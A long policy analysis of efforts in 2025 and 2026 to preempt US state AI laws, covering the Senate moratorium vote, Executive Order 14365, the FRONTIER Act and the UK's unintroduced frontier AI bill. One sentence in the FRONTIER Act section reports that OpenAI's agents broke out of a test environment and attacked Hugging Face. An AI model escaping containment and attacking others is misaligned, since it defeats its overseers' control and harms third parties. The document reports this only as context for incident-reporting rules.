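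The two sponsors of the successful amendment did not oppose federal preemption in principle either. Blackburn said Congress could not block state laws until it had passed its own preemptive laws on children's safety and privacy. Cantwell said the result would let senators work on a national framework. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, later linked the result to how the drafters had fitted the clause to the reconciliation rules.

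The vote is still good evidence that, by the end of June, a ten-year ban with no federal standards had very little open support in the Senate. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) describes the measure as the top priority for companies including Microsoft and Meta, and says that the White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios backed it. Even so, only one senator voted to keep it. But anyone who read the count as 99 senators against preemption would have overestimated the opposition to the next attempt.

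### Arguments for and against a moratorium

Supporters mainly argued that a patchwork of state laws would make AI too difficult to develop and sell across the country. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told Cruz at the May hearing that he could hardly imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulation", a remark PBS later quoted. The burden would fall most heavily on small companies, which cannot afford lawyers in every state. It would also grow as more states legislated, even if each law were sensible on its own.

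One reply is that the 50 sets of rules were a prediction, and that most of the laws already in force were narrower. Cantwell cited laws on robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving vehicles, and Texas, Cruz's own state, had just passed a law on licensing self-driving vehicles. A company can also often satisfy several states by following the strictest one's law. This works when the laws differ in how much they require, but not when they conflict or define their terms differently, so the strength of the argument depends on the details of the laws rather than how many there are.

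The constitutional argument starts from Congress's power over interstate commerce. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, said in an article carried by The Financial Express that "AI doesn't understand state borders", and concluded that the federal government should set the rules. Congress can override state laws on products that cross state lines. The House's clause was unusual because it would have overridden state laws without setting any federal rules for AI developers.

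That could have led to a lawsuit. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court held that Congress may not order state legislatures not to pass laws, and that a valid preemption provision must regulate private parties. States could have argued that the House's clause regulated only them. Defenders of the clause could have cited the 1978 airline deregulation law, which is also worded as a limit on states. The Court explained in *Murphy* that this wording in effect gave airlines a right to operate free of state rules on prices and routes. The Senate's version mostly avoided the problem, because Congress has more freedom to attach conditions to federal money.

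Both sides cited competition with China. Supporters argued that American companwould develop AI faster under one set of rules, and Cruz told the Senate that China "hated the deal". Seventeen Republican governors accepted that the competition was important but wrote that "America should not sacrifice the health and safety and prosperity of its people" to win it. Cantwell said the moratorium would stop states from acting against Chinese AI companies such as DeepSeek. Neither side's speeches in the final days included an estimate of how much state laws were slowing American developers, which is needed to judge the supporters' claim.

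The central objection was that Congress had nothing to replace the state laws with. Senator Jeff Merkley of Oregon complained in a speech on 3 June, printed in the Congressional Record as *AI Civil Rights Act* (2025), that the bill imposed a blanket ban on state rules without any plan for the risks. On the night of the vote, Blackburn told colleagues that the Senate "cannot legislate on emerging technology", listed bills on privacy and digital copies of people that it had failed to pass, and said that the states had acted instead.

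Supporters replied that a federal law would follow. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who works on AI policy in the House, hoped it would take "months, not years", according to NOTUS's *House Republicans Want to Block States From Regulating AI*. Republicans on his committee also argued that a growing number of state laws would make a national standard harder to write, as Government Technology's *House Republicans Push 10-Year Ban on State AI Regulation* reports. That is plausible, since each state law gives some officials and companies a reason to defend it.

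But a moratorium could have made a federal law less likely, because companies that already had relief from state rules would have had less reason to support federal ones. If Obernolte's estimate was right, ten years was also much longer than Congress needed. The drafters could have answered much of the objection with a ban of a year or two that lapsed if Congress failed to act. The five-year compromise shortened the moratorium but did not commit Congress to passing a federal law.

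Much of the disagreement therefore depended on what people expected Congress to do. The moratorium could look like a brief pause to someone who expected a serious federal statute within a year, but like ten years without AI-specific protections to someone who expected none. Blackburn's list of stalled bills was evidence for the second view. There was at least one recent exception, a bipartisan law against distributing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, which the president signed in the week of the House vote.

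### The evidence people used

Cantwell relied mainly on letters from state officials. The National Association of Attorneys General sent one on 16 May, five days after the clause appeared, signed by 40 attorneys general from both parties. They warned that the moratorium would affect "hundreds of existing and pending state laws". *Cantwell Shines a Light on the Ugly in Republicans’ Big Beautiful Bill*, another release on the Commerce Committee's site, recounts that she entered the letter into the Senate's record on 29 June and read from it. She described the signatories as people who "basically know the laws on their books".

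In the same speech she entered into the record the letter from the 17 Republican governors, whom Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas had organised in the last days of June. They were a majority of the country's Republican governors, so Republican senators could not easily dismiss the opposition as partisan. Sanders credited Blackburn with leading the defence of the states. Blackburn named governors, state legislators and attorneys general among those a compromise had to protect.

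On 3 June, 260 state legislators from all 50 states had also written to Congress to object. On 24 June the bipartisan National Conference of State Legislatures, whose president was then a Utah state senator, restated its opposition in a press release (NCSL, 2025).

Officials could write these letters in days because they already knew their own laws and only had to agree on a text. The letters were good evidence that the clause would affect a lot of legislation and that politicians in both parties would resent it, but much weaker evidence about whether the laws worked or what they cost.

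Both sides also used counts of state laws and bills:

- In the week the House text appeared, MultiState's *Congress’ Plan to Break Up the Patchwork of State AI Laws* counted 99 AI-related laws that states had passed in 2024 and 61 so far in 2025.
- The Spokesman-Review cited a count by the National Conference of State Legislatures of more than 1,000 AI bills in the 2025 sessions.
- Cantwell said that 24 states had adopted AI legislation in 2024.

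MultiState tracks legislation for clients and NCSL tracks it for legislators, so both could supply figures almost immediately. But the figures measure different things. Most bills never become law, and an "AI-related" law may only set up a study group. MultiState asked how many of the laws it had counted would fall under the moratorium, and suggested that the wording was aimed at broad measures such as Colorado's AI act.

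Both sides cited the volume of state AI legislation. Reason, a libertarian magazine, pointed to the nearly 1,000 bills waiting in state legislatures as a warning about what the Senate had allowed. The attorneys general argued that the public would lose the protections in hundreds of existing and pending laws.

*AI Law Preemption Report* (2025), a legal analysis, came closer to answering the question MultiState had asked. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, published it on 6 June, 26 days after the House text appeared and one day after the Senate's. The report sorted state laws by subject, including harms from generative AI, and assessed how likely the moratorium was to void each one. It concluded that the moratorium could void a wide range of consumer and public-interest laws. The group opposed the moratorium and no court had interpreted it, so these were informed predictions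 from one side. Still, a senator could have used them to judge whether a particular law in their state was likely to survive.

Such an analysis could go out of date quickly, because the clause kept changing:

| Date in 2025 | Version | States affected | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 May | House committee | All | Ten years |
| 22 May | Full House, with an exemption for criminal laws | All | Ten years |
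| 5 June | Senate Commerce Committee | Those that took the new broadband money | Ten years |
| 30 June | Cruz and Blackburn's amendment, with qualified protection for several kinds of general law | Those that took the new broadband money | Five years |

Unlike the House version, the Senate's did not require every state to comply, so anyone relying on a report about the House version would have overestimated the Senate version's reach. Opponents of the last version had about a day to work out what "undue or disproportionate burden" might mean.

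Technical research on AI safety had no visible part in the closing argument. Blackburn spoke about children and about performers' names and voices, and Cruz spoke about China and left-wing regulation. Neither mentioned a finding about what frontier models can do, although the moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing safety duties on the companies that build them. PBS reported that AI safety advocates opposed the moratorium, but their reason was that it would help the industry avoid accountability.

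Findings about dangerous capabilities might not have changed many votes in any case. A senator who learned that a model could help someone make a biological weapon might have wanted to preserve the states' power to act while Congress did nothing, or might have decided that a national threat needed a single federal rule. Evidence on how much state laws conflicted, or what it cost a developer to comply with several at once, would have been more relevant to the Senate's decision.

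## Federal preemption after the Senate vote, July 2025 to December 2026

The 99-to-1 vote removed the preemption clause from one bill, but supporters could still pursue preemption through other legislation. By 19 November 2025, less than five months later, Republican members of Congress were again circulating language to stop states from enforcing their AI laws, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*.

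Party leaders hoped to add the preemption language to the National Defense Authorization Act, and President Trump publicly encouraged them. The Byrd rule did not apply to the defence bill, but the bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, including at least seven from outside the Republican party. Negotiators released the final text on 7 December without a preemption clause. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) counts this as the second failed attempt in Congress.

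Neither chamber voted on the clause separately, so nobody can tell from the defeat how many members supported it. In the 18 days between Quinlan's report and the final text, outsiders had no official wording to analyse.

### Executive Order 14365

Four days after the defence bill's text came out, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. Its stated policy is "a minimally burdensome national policy framework for AI". Until Congress enacts one, the order uses lawsuits, grants and federal agencies to put pressure on state laws. The White House's *Executive Order 14365* (2025) sets these tasks:

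| Official | Task | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney General | Set up an AI Litigation Task Force, whose sole job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the policy | 10 January 2026 |
| Secretary of Commerce | Publish an evaluation identifying "onerous" state AI laws and any that the task force should challenge | 11 March 2026 |
| Secretary of Commerce | Make states with onerous laws ineligible for some broadband money, as far as federal law allows | 11 March 2026 |
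| Chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs | 11 March 2026 |
| Chair of the Federal Communications Commission | Begin considering a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws | 90 days after Commerce publishes its evaluation |
| Two White House advisers | Recommend legislation that preempts conflicting state laws | None |

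The order again tied broadband funding to state AI laws, as the clause that the Senate removed in July had done. The condition applies to "non-deployment funds" in the BEAD programme, which is the money left once states have paid to build their networks. Cruz's clause had offered states new money that they could decline, whereas the order threatened money from the original programme. Cantwell had warned that Cruz's wording would also put that original money at risk. The order also directed every agency to consider attaching similar conditions to its discretionary grants. A state with an AI law the administration disliked could still qualify for a grant by signing a binding agreement not to enforce the law during the grant period, which would in effect create a moratorium in that state.

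An executive order cannot cancel a state law, and the law firm Taft points out in *Executive Order 14365* that this order overturns no existing or proposed state AI law. Companies must keep complying with each state law until Congress overrides it or a court blocks it, so the order's legal effect depends on how good the government's arguments are.

Parts of the order look legally weak. It suggests that state AI laws may unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce because they affect companies in other states. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to a California law on how farmers house pigs, although nearly all the farmers who would bear the cost were in other states. The broadband condition also looks weak, because the Supreme Court requires Congress to state the conditions on federal grants clearly, and the 2021 law that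 created BEAD does not mention state AI laws.

The free speech argument is more serious. The order directs Commerce to identify laws that force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they moderate certain kinds of content. A developer could argue that a duty to publish its views on catastrophic risk is similar. A state could reply that it is requiring facts about a product's safety, and that courts are more lenient toward requirements of that kind.

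The order lists subjects that the recommended legislation must leave to the states, including child safety, data centre infrastructure and state governments' own use of AI. These exemptions do not bind the task force or limit the grant conditions. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, threatened to sue over the order. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia also objected, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

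### Colorado and Utah

Federal threats can change what a state does long before a judge rules. A legislature considering an AI bill has to allow for the cost of a lawsuit and the possible loss of federal grants, while the administration only has to write a letter or file a complaint.

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was the only state law the order singled out. It required companies that develop or use AI for important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. According to the order, the Act "may even force AI models to produce false results". xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the Justice Department both challenged the Act in court. On 14 May 2026, before any ruling, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, said the new law removed "many important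 safety and testing requirements" (quoted in Broadband Breakfast, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

The federal government deserves only part of the credit for this. Colorado's legislature had already postponed the Act from 1 February to 30 June 2026 in August 2025, more than three months before the order. Polis had also asked for changes when he signed the original Act in 2024. The lawsuits probably made a rewrite more urgent, but companies and the governor had wanted one for two years. The original Act never took effect, and anyone who had developed methods for its required assessments lost their main audience 47 days before the duties were due to begin.

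The evidence of federal influence is more direct in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed HB 286, which applied to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. The bill would have required the largest of these developers to publish safety plans and report incidents to a state office within 15 days, and it would have allowed whistleblowers to sue. Developers of popular chatbots that children could access would also have needed a child protection plan.

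On 12 February, with about three weeks of Utah's session left, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that the administration was "categorically opposed" to the bill and called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Fiefia has since said he withdrew it, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). Both accounts could be true if he gave up on the bill because senators would not pass it.

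The administration was not asking for amendments in that letter, so evidence about the bill's merits was unlikely to change its position. The bill failed even though it included a child protection plan and the order had told the president's advisers to leave child safety to the states.

Other states continued to legislate. Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, signed a broad AI law, SB 5, although the technology industry had asked him to veto it. Illinois legislators passed SB 315, on the safety of frontier models, in May. A White House letter probably has more influence in a legislature controlled by the president's party, but even there the effect may not last. Fiefia unseated a Republican state senator in June with 69.5% of the primary vote, and he plans to reintroduce the bill in 2027.

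### The FTC's proposed statement

The order's deadline for the FTC was 11 March 2026. The commission acted on 1 July, 112 days late, and its 2 to 0 vote only opened a proposed statement for comment. NIST had met its main deadline under Executive Order 14110 to the day, so deadlines in executive orders vary in how well they predict when agencies will act.

The order asked the FTC to explain a theory of preemption based on the federal ban on deceiving consumers. Under this theory, if a state requires a developer to alter a model's truthful outputs, for instance to make its results more equal between groups, the altered outputs would mislead the people who rely on them. The developer could not obey both laws, and federal law prevails in such a conflict. According to Broadband Breakfast, the proposed statement would treat a law like Colorado's AI Act as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts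 with a federal regulatory scheme".

The second step is doubtful. Colorado's Act required reasonable care, and a lender could have met that duty by testing its system and removing an input that unfairly disadvantaged some applicants. Neither measure requires a false output. Colorado had also replaced the Act, the obvious example of the problem, 48 days before the FTC voted.

EPIC raised a more basic objection in its comments of 31 July, writing that "the FTC does not have the authority to preempt state law". The commission could fairly reply that it is only describing what an existing statute already does, but then the statement would have little legal force of its own. A policy statement does not bind judges, and in 2024 the Supreme Court told them not to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. Companies could still cite the statement in court, and a cautious legislature might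 drop a bill to avoid a dispute over preemption. At the end of November the statement was still a proposal.

### What each federal proposal would bar

Only Congress could give the administration the national rule it wanted. During 2026 the proposals for one became narrower, though not in every respect.

| Proposal | State rules it would displace | State rules it would leave | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
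| White House framework, 20 March, on the terms the order set | AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy | Child safety, data centre infrastructure, states' own use of AI | None in the order |
| Great American AI Act, draft of 4 June | Laws specifically regulating the development of AI models | General laws, and rules on deployment and use | Three years, unless Congress renews it |
| FRONTIER Act, 23 July | Duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports | General laws, rules for deployers and users, protection of minors, states' own use of AI | None |
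| Representative Trahan's outline, 19 November | Rules on the bill's subjects that protect people less than the bill does | More protective rules | Unknown until she publishes the text |

The White House framework was a set of recommendations that someone in Congress still had to turn into a bill. EPIC called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, welcomed the framework's urgency.

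### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had expected a federal law within months of the 2025 moratorium, published a 269-page draft bill with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Unlike the moratorium, the draft included federal rules for AI developers. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives were in immediate danger. They would also have to hire licensed auditors every six months. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that the draft would give CAISI, the renamed US AI Safety Institute, $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029.

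In exchange, states would lose the power to regulate AI development for three years. The restriction covers state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, as quoted in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). States could still regulate what happens once a company deploys a model.

Commentators disagreed about whether the draft would preempt state laws on frontier models. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* said it would not, while DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that it could preempt all three, in California, New York and Illinois. Trahan's office said that the bill would "federalize" them. The office also named two other California laws that the bill would reach: AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part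 of SB 942, on watermarking AI content. A sponsor's account is better evidence of the bill's intended scope than a newspaper's summary, though it does not bind a court.

The boundary between development and deployment is also hard to draw. If a state requires a chatbot to respond safely to a suicidal teenager, it regulates how people use the product, but the developer may have to retrain the model to comply. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court". The co-chairs of the House Democrats' commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". The draft was supported by two technology trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council.

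A three-year limit on preemption is defensible because it gives Congress time to see whether a federal system works and then makes it decide whether to keep it. But Broadband Breakfast reports that the federal transparency and audit duties would have expired on the same schedule. After waiting three years, states could have had neither federal rules nor recent laws of their own.

### The FRONTIER Act

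The sponsors asked for comments on the draft and accepted them for seven weeks. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, explains that the sponsors then split up the draft because the whole would have gone to as many as eight House committees. Eleven bills on subjects such as research and education cleared the Science Committee in July. The rules for frontier developers became a separate bill, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act (FRONTIER Act), which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July as H.R. 9925.

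The bill would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's order, and would add heavier duties for bigger companies. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines "very large" developers as those with revenue above $5 billion that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years. They would have to retain an independent verification organisation, a licensed private body with continuing access to their records. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend, initially for 45 days, a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

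Section 9 of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), as the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan published it, bars states from adopting or enforcing any rule that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas:

- disclosure of how developers manage catastrophic risks, what their tests for those risks found, and related facts about their models;
- audits or evaluations of that work by outsiders, including any duty to give them access to models, weights or data;
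- reports to government of safety or security incidents.

Section 9 covers far fewer state laws than the June draft. For example, a state could again require a summary of training data for copyright or privacy reasons. But the June freeze would have lapsed after three years, while section 9 has no expiry date, so states would lose their power over the subjects it covers until Congress restored it.

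The wording also leaves open whether the clause covers existing state laws. "New" could mean duties that a state creates after the federal law passes, which would spare existing laws. But the sponsors' summary names the existing frontier safety laws, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, as the clause's targets.

The clause on incidents may apply to more developers than the federal duties do. It covers incidents "involving an AI model", and the section counts anyone who builds, trains or owns a model as a developer. But only developers above 10^26 operations would have to report to the federal government. A state might therefore be unable to require an incident report from a smaller developer, even though that developer had no federal duty to report. General laws, including those on data breaches, would still apply, but they would not cover a model that escaped its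 developer's control without exposing anyone's data.

Some critics of the June draft viewed the July bill more favorably. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the draft because its preemption reached too far, called the bill "the best proposal (so far)". The quote comes from a release by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*, which naturally presents this as a success. Still, the sponsors did narrow the preemption that the group had objected to. People who sent precise objections to the wording in those seven weeks had a real chance to change it, which opponents of the 2025 moratorium never had in committee.

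Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, objected to the bill's remaining preemption and its lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations. OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face that month, which gave the bill's supporters a new example of the risks. In a release from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and co-sponsor, cited the escape as the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

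If the bill became law, it would create some unusually clear policy windows. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for developers' safety plans, rules for licensing auditors, and criteria for when a changed model needs a new assessment. The public could comment on each. Researchers would know the questions well in advance, but they would not know the exact deadlines until the president signed the bill.

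Trahan told reporters on 9 June that "something needs to happen this year", according to Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026). By September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a full House vote in December on a combined bill.

### The elections and floor preemption

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives them at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. Before the election, Trahan needed a Republican partner to get a hearing. From January, Democratic leaders will decide which bills reach the floor, so Obernolte will need her or another Democrat to pass any preemption in the new House.

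AI was prominent in the campaign. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. This is weak evidence of their views on preemption because the question combined AI with data centres, and a voter angry about a data centre's effect on electricity bills may have no opinion on who should audit frontier models.

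On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act. It replaces the bar in section 9 with floor preemption, so state laws more protective than the bill would remain in force, and the federal standard would apply wherever a state had a weaker law or none. She has not released the full text. According to Lau and colleagues, Politico reported that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when developers use AI systems to help build more capable ones. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

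He does not appear to have explained his hesitation publicly, but it is easy to understand. The July bill gave the industry one set of rules on catastrophic risk in exchange for audits and reporting. If the federal rules were only a floor, companies would still face the audits and reporting, and California could add further requirements. Obernolte's office had presented the original bill as a national framework in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), and the sponsors' summary had promised to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

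A federal floor also needs a test for which law is more protective. Suppose a state requires incident reports within three days, sooner than the federal law does, but sets lower fines. A court could reach different answers depending on whether it compared the laws as a whole or one provision at a time. Drafters could avoid most of this problem by letting states add duties in any area as long as a company can comply with both laws.

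Alan Butler, EPIC's president, proposed something close to this at a panel in Washington on 1 December. Keith reports that he wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections and leave courts to resolve direct conflicts. Schruers, on the same panel, said the real question was whether there would be "a harmonized national approach or not". Fiefia opposed broad preemption and said "three years is a lifetime in AI", but he accepted that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. His own Utah bill deals with many of the same risks, so there may be more room for agreement than one would expect from the slogans.

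Even a united Democratic party could not pass a federal floor without Republican votes. Its 56 senators would need four Republicans to end debate, and President Trump could veto the bill. Overriding a veto would take about 30 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Trump's order calls for a law that forbids conflicting state rules, which is close to the opposite of a floor. A bill that gives Republicans no concession on uniform rules is therefore unlikely to become law before 2029, unless a serious incident changes the politics. A Democratic House is just as unlikely to accept the terms of June 2026.

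H.R. 9925 has almost no time left. It expires with the current Congress on 3 January 2027, as do the eleven bills that cleared the Science Committee, and the Energy and Commerce Committee does not appear to have held the hearing that Obernolte wanted by 2 December. Trahan can reintroduce her version in the new Congress, but it will have to start again in committee. This year's defence bill is still unfinished, and members of both parties are trying to add chip export controls to it. A late AI provision is therefore possible, though no public report suggests that negotiators are considering preemption.

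The states will meanwhile have more reason to legislate. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. As a California state senator, Scott Wiener wrote SB 53, one of the laws that the July bill targeted. He won a seat in the House and will be able to vote on that bill's successor.

### The $600 billion estimate

In November 2025, while Republicans were trying to preempt state AI laws through the defence bill, Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the tech trade group CCIA, estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, which Wagener expects because companies would adopt AI faster. Only the remaining $39 billion or so, 6.5% of the total,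 could come from lower government spending.

The revenue figure implies that state AI laws would reduce national output by about 1% in an average year. Federal revenue has averaged about 17% of GDP over the past half-century. At that rate, the economy would have to produce roughly $3.3 trillion more over the decade, or about $330 billion a year, to yield $561 billion in tax. An effect that large is possible if AI turns out to be enormously productive and state laws seriously delay its use, but both assumptions are CCIA's own, and no independent estimate supports the total.

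The same analysis counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which states enacted 131. Those counts cannot establish a delay of that size, because most of the bills failed and many of the laws that passed are narrow. An official estimate would probably be much lower, because the Congressional Budget Office normally assumes that a bill will not change the size of the economy. Its standard method would therefore leave out most of the $561 billion.

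The figure assumes that federal law would displace state AI laws in general, but Congress is now considering narrower proposals. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would displace only a few state duties on frontier developers, and Trahan's revision would leave the stricter ones in place. Neither version would do much to speed up AI adoption by hospitals or banks.

Schruers offered more persuasive evidence at the December panel, where he pointed out that some states require online services to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information services could use to do so. A company cannot solve that problem by following the strictest law. But these are laws on children's safety online, which the FRONTIER Act would leave to the states. For the laws the bill does target, the useful figure would be one developer's cost of complying with California, New York and Illinois law together,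 compared with a single federal regime. CCIA's estimate does not isolate that cost.

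## The UK frontier AI bill that was promised and not introduced, July 2024 to September 2026

British ministers never published a frontier AI bill, so outsiders had to prepare for it using one sentence in a speech and whatever ministers and their colleagues told journalists. In Washington, opponents of preemption usually had a text to attack, even if it appeared late.

In the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, twelve days after Keir Starmer became prime minister, the Labour government said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on developers of the most powerful AI models. The official text, the Prime Minister's Office's *The King's Speech 2024* (2024), gives a bill's name in brackets after most of the promises to legislate, including those on buses and football, but not after the promise on AI. Reuters' *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful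 AI models* (2024) reported that the programme contained more than 35 new bills, but that the government had not proposed a specific law on AI. *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*, by the lawyers Edwards and Bond, notes that some of the press had expected a named AI bill.

Labour had promised more during the election campaign. Its manifesto pledged "binding regulation on the handful of companies" that build the most powerful models, as Jones (2026) notes in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*. Jones calls the wording of the speech "somewhat more tentative". A promise to "seek to establish" legislation did not commit ministers to introducing a bill by any particular date.

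### What ministers wanted the bill to do

The original plan was narrow. At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, leading developers had agreed that governments could test their models before release. AISI had begun doing so, but no law required the companies to continue. Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary after the election, told the BBC that a Labour government would introduce a "statutory code" requiring companies to share their safety test data, according to Verdict (2024). Harbottle and Lewis' *The King's Speech and the AI Bill* (2024) also links the promise to a June 2024 speech in which Kyle contrasted Labour's plans with the existing voluntary code.

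In November 2024 Kyle told a Financial Times conference that the bill would make the companies' voluntary agreements legally binding and turn AISI, then part of his department, into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run day to day. Press accounts in early 2025 described a stricter duty than sharing data. City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays* reported that companies would have to submit large language models to the institute for testing.

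The government would learn less from a duty to share test data than from a duty to submit the model. A company that only has to share its data chooses the tests and can leave out any it would rather not run, whereas AISI can choose the tests if it has the model. Ministers never publicly settled which duty they meant, which companies it would cover, or what would happen if a model did badly. A bill could have made testing compulsory without giving anyone the power to stop a release.

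Taylor Wessing's *UK AI and data legislation announced in King's Speech* (2024) mentions persistent rumours that the previous Conservative government had also been working on a law to make the voluntary commitments mandatory. In the summer of 2024, a researcher could reasonably have expected a short bill on testing soon, because Labour had a large majority, the measure was limited to a few companies, and the institute that would do the testing already existed.

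### How the date moved

| Date | What people expected | Who said so, and whether on the record | Reason offered | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | A draft bill by the end of the year | Unclear; Lord Holmes recalls the promise without naming who made it | None | No draft appeared |
| November 2024 | A bill in the session then under way | Kyle, on the record | To make voluntary agreements binding | The session ended in 2026 without one |
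| February 2025 | A delay until at least summer 2025 | Three Labour sources, unnamed | Alignment with the Trump administration, and fear of deterring investment | Summer passed without a bill |
| June 2025 | A "comprehensive" bill in the next session, at least a year later | Kyle, on the record, for the plan; unnamed sources for the likely date of May 2026 | A wish to cover both safety and copyright | The next King's Speech left it out |
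| Autumn 2025 | A public consultation | Lord Holmes, writing the following spring; he names no minister | None | He reported that none had appeared |
| 13 May 2026 | No AI bill among the 37 in the King's Speech | The government, on the record by omission | None | Ministers had still not introduced one by late November |

Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer who campaigns for AI legislation, describes the missing draft and consultation in Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* (2026). *UK government expected to delay AI bill to align with the US* (2025), an article by the law firm Lewis Silkin, also says the bill was originally expected at the end of 2024. Neither article cites an official announcement of that date. The evidence for the promised consultation is even weaker because it rests on Holmes's recollection.

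Kyle's statements are firmer, but he tied them to parliamentary sessions, and the session under way when he spoke lasted almost 22 months. In June 2025 he promised a bill in the "next" session (TechMarketView, 2025), which meant May 2026 at the earliest. That session is still running, so ministers could technically keep the promise in 2027, although they did not mention it when the session opened.

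The expected wait also grew. In July 2024 the draft seemed about five months away. In June 2025 the bill was at least eleven months away, and from May 2026 it had no date. A researcher who updated their plans after each report would have had less reason each time to think the wait was nearly over.

### Why ministers kept waiting

Journalists most often attributed the delay to the Trump administration. According to City AM, ministers were reconsidering the bill because of America's deregulatory stance and did not want to discourage investment by American technology companies. Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* likewise blamed fear of a backlash from Washington. But several articles from that period, including Lewis Silkin's and TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*, draw on one Guardian report with anonymous sources, so the number of articles adds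 little evidence for this explanation.

TechRepublic quotes one named politician, Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science and technology committee. She connected the delay to Vice President Vance's and Elon Musk's criticism of regulation. She was well placed to hear what ministers were thinking, but she was outside the government and criticising a decision she had not made.

The timing partly supports this explanation. The draft missed its expected date before Trump took office, so ministers would have had to anticipate his objections, which they could easily have done after his election in November. In February 2025 Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration at the Paris AI summit. By August 2026, however, the White House was trying to persuade companies to submit their models for security tests, according to ITPro's *Reports*. Those tests looked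 likely to stay voluntary, so a compulsory British scheme would still have gone further. Ministers did not introduce one, even though it would by then have clashed less obviously with American policy.

The only explanation a minister gave on the record was a wish for a broader bill. Tech Monitor's *UK defers AI regulation bill* says Kyle's new version would cover both safety and copyright. Copyright was then the most heated AI question in Parliament. Writers, musicians and other rights holders objected to companies training models on their work without permission, and the dispute dominated the final exchanges between the Commons and the Lords over a separate data bill. By offering a full AI bill later, Kyle could answer peers who wanted copyright protections in the data bill immediately.

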